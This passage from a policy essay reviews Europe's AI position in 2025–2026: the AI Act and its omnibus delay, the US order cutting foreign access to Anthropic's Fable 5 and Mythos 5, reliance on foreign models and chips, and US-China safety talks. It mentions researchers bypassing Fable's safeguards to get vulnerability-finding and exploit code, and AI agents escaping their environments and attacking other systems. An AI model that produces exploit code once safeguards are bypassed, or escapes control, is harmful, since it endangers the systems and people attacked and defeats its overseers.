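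Erixon had an unusual ally in Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal at the Commission and has since left. In September 2025 Mazzini told the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that lawmakers had rushed to add the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT and should halt the Act's implementation. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* takes up his complaint about alarm and time pressure and predicts that the Act and the GDPR together will cause Europe to miss the AI transformation. Unlike Mazzini, Erixon thought the Act's basic legal concepts were also faulty, including the attempt to protect rights through a law about one fast-changing technology.

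Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels, takes the opposite view. In *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), she argues that Europe's real obstacles are too little funding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. She draws much of her evidence from Draghi. In 2023, AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Since 2017, 73% of foundation models had come from the United States and 15% from China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider held 2%. In her view, America and China lead because of investment, computing power and closer cooperation between state and industry, not looser rules.

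Csernatoni's figures support the 2023 article's claim that the real competition is between the United States and China. The AI Act is also unlikely to have caused Europe's weak position, because most of the figures describe the years before the EU adopted it in 2024, and Bildt had already called Europe's situation in AI grim in 2020, before the Act was proposed. Erixon argued that expected rules may put investors off, and Csernatoni conceded that Europe's reputation for strictness deters founders and venture capitalists, whether or not Europe deserves it. But this effect could be small compared with the eightfold gap in venture capital.

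This objection about timing doesn't refute Erixon's broader argument, because the GDPR is several years older than the Act. But he had no measurement of the combined cost of the EU's digital laws, and he admitted that the effect of each was hard to gauge. Although he was the Act's harshest critic, he also had a "hunch" that changing or delaying the AI Act alone wouldn't have much impact on technology or the economy, which is fairly close to the view of the Act's defender.

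A third argument concerns start-ups. *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi 2025) compares founding a company in different member states. In Estonia a founder fills in an online form in ten minutes and pays about €200. In Belgium the notary alone costs more than €1,000, and the formalities can take weeks. A firm that expands into another country then faces that country's rules on hiring and raising capital. Sten Tamkivi invests in young technology companies and was an early executive at Skype, so he knows these obstacles first-hand. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules.

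They pointed out that the Act's safety requirements for the most capable general-purpose models apply to only about ten companies in the world, all rich enough to pay for outside testing. This is convincing for those models, but it doesn't address the start-up that sells a high-risk system, which is the case behind the 10% estimate and the one where the Act could hurt a small European firm.

The stop-sign comparison has a weakness, because a country that makes no cars still needs stop signs if foreign cars fill its roads. Most companies bound by the strictest model rules are American or Chinese, so relaxing those rules would mainly help Europe's competitors. Europe would still have to find the money and computing power to build its own models.

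### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official copy of the Council's announcement, records the final adoption on 29 June. Without the amendments, most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August. The new dates below come from SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

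| Provision | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where firms test systems under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
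| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems and a year for those built into products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. That is seven years after the Commission proposed it. Bildt and his co-authors were too optimistic in expecting the rules to apply two to three years after adoption. They also expected the EU to complete a companion directive on liability for AI, which the Commission has since abandoned.

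Kristersson got roughly what he had asked for, but Erixon had called a pause of this length too short. In its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament stressed that the measures would help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Critics of the Act complained about this continuity. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thought Brussels had only bought itself time.

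The omnibus partly supports the 2023 assessment. EU lawmakers now accept that they asked for control before companies and regulators were ready to exercise it, and they justified the change on grounds of competitiveness. But they kept the high-risk duties and added a ban, so compliance costs will come later without being much lower. A later deadline also doesn't create European AI companies, so most of any capability problem Europe had in 2023 remains.

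### Powers over general-purpose models

The omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model on the European market or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

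The first big test of these powers came from the kind of incident that had alarmed Bildt that summer. On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the existing rules were adequate to deal with AI agents that escape control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). There is a good legal case for her position. Uuk and Tamkivi count loss of control among the dangers that outside testing is meant to catch, and an agent that breaks out of its environment and attacks other systems also involves the developer's duties on incidents and security. The EU can therefore start asking questions without a new law.

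Virkkunen's assurance is open to challenge because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If an agent escapes during testing of an unreleased model, the developer can argue that the Act doesn't yet cover that model. The Commission could answer that a company with other models on the European market has to manage risk throughout their development, or that an escaped agent is no longer just a test. Until a court or a formal decision settles this, the assurance is a legal position that the Commission still has to defend.

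The Commission can keep a dangerous American or Chinese model off the European market, but an agent running on servers abroad can still use that model to attack a European bank. A fine might deter the developer, but it comes after the damage. Bildt's preference for talks between Washington and Beijing makes sense here, because those governments have far more direct power over the companies concerned.

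These events weaken the stop-sign criticism reported in the 2023 article, because the danger that critics thought Europe was regulating too early had arrived by 2026. They fit the article's own, vaguer sentence about balance better. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a way both to address risks and to put Europe in a leading position, but addressing risks doesn't necessarily put Europe in the lead. To judge whether a developer has contained its model, the Commission needs people who understand such models as well as the developer does, and most people who have built one work in the United States or China.

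## 2026: dependence on American and Chinese AI

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strict safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the US government barred foreigners everywhere from using either version.

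According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. It covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern behind it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. The order still allowed Americans to use the two models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

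Anthropic later explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and got the same results. The company was defending its own product, but if its tests are right, foreigners cut off by the order could still get the same help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from a Chinese model.

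| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Washington lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The company promised US officials expanded early access to its most capable future models for testing before release.

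### Bildt's lesson

Two days after the order, Carl Bildt called the news a cold shower in a post on his Swedish blog, *Om toppmöten med både G7 och EU* (Bildt, 2026). He wrote that the political lesson for the rest of the world was that "we cannot rely on having access to these advanced American AI models". A month later, in his July survey of AI, he wrote that Washington could restrict the use of such models without warning, and that Europe had received a "brutal warning" of where its dependence might lead.

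Bildt got some details wrong and left others out. In June he named the White House and Fable, but the Commerce Department sent the letter, which also covered Mythos 5. He didn't mention that Americans had lost access too. In July he wrote that the US administration had earlier prohibited the spread of the first Mythos model for a while because of its hacking abilities. But according to Howard (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use*, Anthropic first decided to keep Mythos from the public, having called it "too dangerous" for ordinary customers. Bildt published the July post twelve days after Washington lifted the controls but didn't mention that they had been lifted, so a Swedish reader could have thought the ban was still in force.

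The lesson still holds despite this, because it rests on what Washington showed it could do. Kahn (2026) drew much the same lesson in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, published in the American magazine Fortune after the ban had ended. He described a licensing system that the US government officially denies exists, with officials apparently making up the rules as they go. He wrote that customers had learned it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential, a view he found especially common in Europe. Anthropic was not the only company affected, since Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

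However, the June order covered Anthropic's latest models, so a European hospital using an older one lost nothing. The American government also has a reason not to repeat the order, because it wants the world to buy American AI. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry (2026) argued that the order had hurt that aim. But the new arrangement for early testing could make restrictions less visible, because US officials could object to a model before Europeans ever had access to it.

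The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access along with everyone else, and Brussels had to raise the matter with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported. Politicians who agree on little else called for European AI sovereignty. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists among them Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. Bildt expected such calls but wrote that developing European models and relying on them was "considerably easier said than done".

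### Chinese models and Mistral

In June Bildt also predicted that many users would now rely more on Chinese models, which performed almost as well. His July survey explains that American companies mostly sell access to closed models on their own servers, because they need the income to cover enormous development costs. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Bildt put these perhaps a few months behind the leading American models. He thought their much lower price would make them far more attractive in large parts of the world, and that the Fable order had given China a first-class sales argument.

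An open-weight model solves the problem that the order exposed. Once a Swedish bank has a copy on its own machines, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. But the bank still depends on a Chinese company for the next version, and that company has no obligation to keep giving its models away. Kahn adds that Western firms risk their reputations by using Chinese models and that the US government may try to stop American companies from using them, which would matter to a European firm with American subsidiaries. He also notes that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Bildt, who worries about AI-assisted hacking, described the appeal of these models but didn't recommend that Europe adopt them.

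Bildt judged Europe to be "markedly behind". He called Mistral, the leading European AI company, based in France, impressive but still not at the forefront, and said it needed very large amounts of capital. He estimated that the five leading American companies would invest $500–600 billion in 2026 alone. He described this as money for new models, though much of it pays for data centres that also serve existing customers. The scale is right, however, as Meta's spending alone is about $145 billion, according to Kahn's newsletter. By comparison, Mistral's largest funding round before then, in September 2025, raised €1.7 billion.

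Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, naturally makes the case for European AI, warning on a Mistral AI page about growing reliance on "foreign dominance". *AI nationalism, Europe included* (2026), a post on the American economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that if Mistral became Europe's answer to OpenAI, other Europeans would depend heavily on the French, and France would depend on one private company with great influence over its politics. The concern about a single company is reasonable. But relying on France seems less dangerous than relying on the United States, because EU law gives a French government much less room to cut off German customers than Washington has to cut off foreigners, and Mistral has released many of its models with open weights.

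Even if Mistral succeeds, Europe will still depend on American companies for most of the chips that run its AI. Gerut (2026) reported on this problem in *'Getting control where we can'*, from a June conference where Mistral's technology chief spoke. Washington could restrict chip supplies much as it restricted Fable, although chips already installed in European data centres would keep working.

### What ASML can and can't do

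Bildt found it paradoxical that the whole industry depends on a European company. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. He wrote that nothing in Europe today was likely to have greater strategic importance for the future. By his account, ASML builds about sixty of these machines a year, each from some 100,000 components, and has around 5,000 suppliers.

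The figures are roughly right. ASML sold 44 such machines in 2024, so sixty is plausible for 2026 after an expansion but too high for earlier years. The company says each machine has about 100,000 parts. The 5,000 suppliers serve all of ASML, including its many older and simpler products.

Withholding ASML's machines would be a slow way for Europe to answer the next American ban, because the machines are several steps removed from the models. ASML sells to chip manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which make processors for designers such as Nvidia. Cloud companies and AI developers fill data centres with those processors and then train models on them. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, Anthropic's models would run as before. Chip production would suffer later, as factories failed to expand and existing machines went without service. The damage would be serious, but it would hit Taiwan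 and South Korea first. The threat might deter Washington from a long embargo, but it wouldn't restore a European agency's access to Mythos within a week.

Europe does not fully control this monopoly either. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, which gives Washington legal and practical leverage over the machines, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let the company ship its most advanced ones to China. Bildt wrote in the same post that American restrictions on semiconductors had partly slowed China down but had also led it to invest heavily in its own technology. If Europe restricted access to ASML's machines to put pressure on other countries, they would probably invest in alternatives too.

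In 2025 ASML, Europe's strongest technology company, also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and became its largest shareholder. That investment already helps with the weakness Bildt saw in Mistral, but even ASML can't match what the American giants spend.

### Dearer Chinese cars

Bildt's June post discussed China at greater length than Fable. EU leaders were about to meet to discuss competitiveness, and he thought attention in Brussels was shifting to a "China shock 2.0" and to measures against Chinese "overcapacity". He considered that term far from clear, since a country that makes more of a product than it needs is simply an exporter. Germany and Sweden, whose overall trade surpluses were larger than China's in relative terms, had little interest in treating this as a sin.

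Bildt accepted the figure that had alarmed others, an EU deficit with China of a billion euros a day, or about €365 billion a year. Elmelund (2026), in *EU i 'Kina-chok'*, gave the same daily figure in September. Bildt was concerned that some Chinese sectors receive large subsidies that break world trade rules, and he thought there ought to be instruments for dealing with those. He was also concerned that Chinese companies had gained a growing technological lead in many fields, which restrictions would do nothing about. Making Chinese cars more expensive in Europe, he wrote, does not make European cars any better on world markets.

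This is a good argument against tariffs as a substitute for innovation, but a weaker one against tariffs that buy time. A European carmaker that loses its home market to subsidised competitors may have no money left to develop a better car, so temporary protection could help it compete abroad later. Dagens PS's *EU-oron över Kina* (2026) reported from the summit that many governments and companies believed Chinese competitors were getting unfair help. Bildt's exception for subsidies would allow some of what they wanted. The EU's extra duties on Chinese electric cars, in place since 2024, are based on a finding of subsidy, so the dispute is partly about when countering subsidies becomes protectionism.

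He expected little from the June summit but feared it would lead to concrete measures later in the year. In September Ursula von der Leyen said the EU was ready to use "all tools" to stop unfair Chinese competition.

The car argument applies only partly to AI. When Europe buys Chinese cars, it risks losing factories and jobs, but the cars keep running, whereas a customer of a closed American model can lose access to it overnight. A government might accept a somewhat worse European model as insurance, just as it keeps oil reserves even though buying oil when needed would be cheaper. Bildt hasn't said whether he would accept this reasoning. In June he called for long-term work on European competitiveness and wrote that the list of what needed doing was well known, but he didn't give the list.

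### What independence would take

The European Commission's main answer is the Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026, which centres on a law on cloud computing and AI and a revision of the EU's semiconductor law. The Commission had earlier set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. More European data centres would help with storing sensitive data and running open-weight models, but much of the dependence would remain if they were filled with American chips and their operators rented out American models.

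Estimates of the cost of full independence differ widely. The EuroStack study, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, backed in 2025, proposed spending about €300 billion over ten years on European alternatives from chips to software. The Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group whose funders include Amazon, Apple and Google, put the cost above €5 trillion. The lower figure comes from people who were promoting the project, and the higher one suits companies that want Europeans to keep buying from them. Spread over ten years, €300 billion is €30 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of what Bildt thought five American companies would invest in 2026. That could pay for useful alternatives in selected areas but is unlikely to pay for parity in all of them.

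In September a group that included the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe should have 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, recommended the same target on 30 November. Europe's present share is under 5%, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Reaching 15% would take far more than tripling Europe's capacity, because global capacity is also growing. If global capacity grew fivefold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow at least fifteenfold.

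Snabe also wants a European design house for chips and European models for research and cybersecurity. Like Bildt, he thinks Europe is far behind in developing AI but can still gain a great deal by using it in industry, provided it acts within 12 to 18 months. *The AI Storm* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CSDS, also puts Europe's industrial strengths first, while calling for continued investment at every level of the technology and better financing for innovation.

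Stronger competition policy would cost much less. It aims to help European customers leave dominant suppliers and to help smaller firms reach those customers. The EU's Data Act is due to ban fees for switching cloud providers from January 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter rules for gatekeepers. A company that can change suppliers quickly would suffer less from another order like the Fable one. But if its only alternatives are American, it would still be exposed to a restriction that covers all American suppliers.

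The remaining option is to accept dependence in many areas and be indispensable in a few. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), an essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent, looks for a third way between total technological sovereignty, which it considers an illusion, and resignation to vassalage. ASML is the obvious European example of a chokepoint, a stage of production that others can't go around. That leverage works slowly, so Europe would also need something for the first weeks of a cut-off, such as open-weight models already running on its own computers. Other proposals are less confrontational. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) recommends more European autonomy that stays "open", and *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (Blockmans, 2026) looks for ways to attain sovereignty in cooperation with the United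 States. This is close to the partnership that Bildt seemed to prefer in 2021.

Bildt appears to have endorsed none of these plans. His praise of ASML comes closest to the case for chokepoints, but he cited the company as evidence that Europe can still succeed in high technology and didn't propose using it against anyone. His dismissive July remark about the Commission's AI initiatives suggests some doubt about another package from Brussels. He also complained at the end of the post that these questions hardly featured in political debate in Sweden or the rest of Europe.

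### Talks between Washington and Beijing

By August, Bildt had turned from the question of who controls AI models to whether anyone controls them. In his post calling for a global dialogue on AI safety, he reported that the United States and China had already had informal contacts and that more formal talks were planned for September. He had also met Americans who opposed any such step because they saw it as a Chinese attempt to slow the United States down.

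Vagerstam (2026) reports in *Har Sverige någon chans att hänga med i AI-utvecklingen?* that Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting on 24 September on a "red telephone" for AI incidents that affect national security, such as AI-run cyberattacks. A hotline can keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't stop agents from escaping.

In November Bildt noticed a change of mood at RAND. In the board's earlier discussions of AI, the race with China had often dominated, and people still spoke of an American lead of six to nine months. Now the experts worried more about the technology itself. New AI tools were finding security holes much faster than anyone could close them, which Bildt called a structural vulnerability. Washington may have applied the Fable order clumsily and on thin evidence, but Bildt takes the danger it cited seriously.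 He wants such models to be controlled more tightly, which might also give Europeans less access to them.

Bildt hasn't said what Europe's role in such talks should be, and European leaders weren't in a hurry to define one either. They discussed the benefits and dangers of AI in Dublin on 13 November and decided to return to the subject in February, a decision Elvis Nilsson (2026) noted with some sarcasm in *Världens undergång?*.
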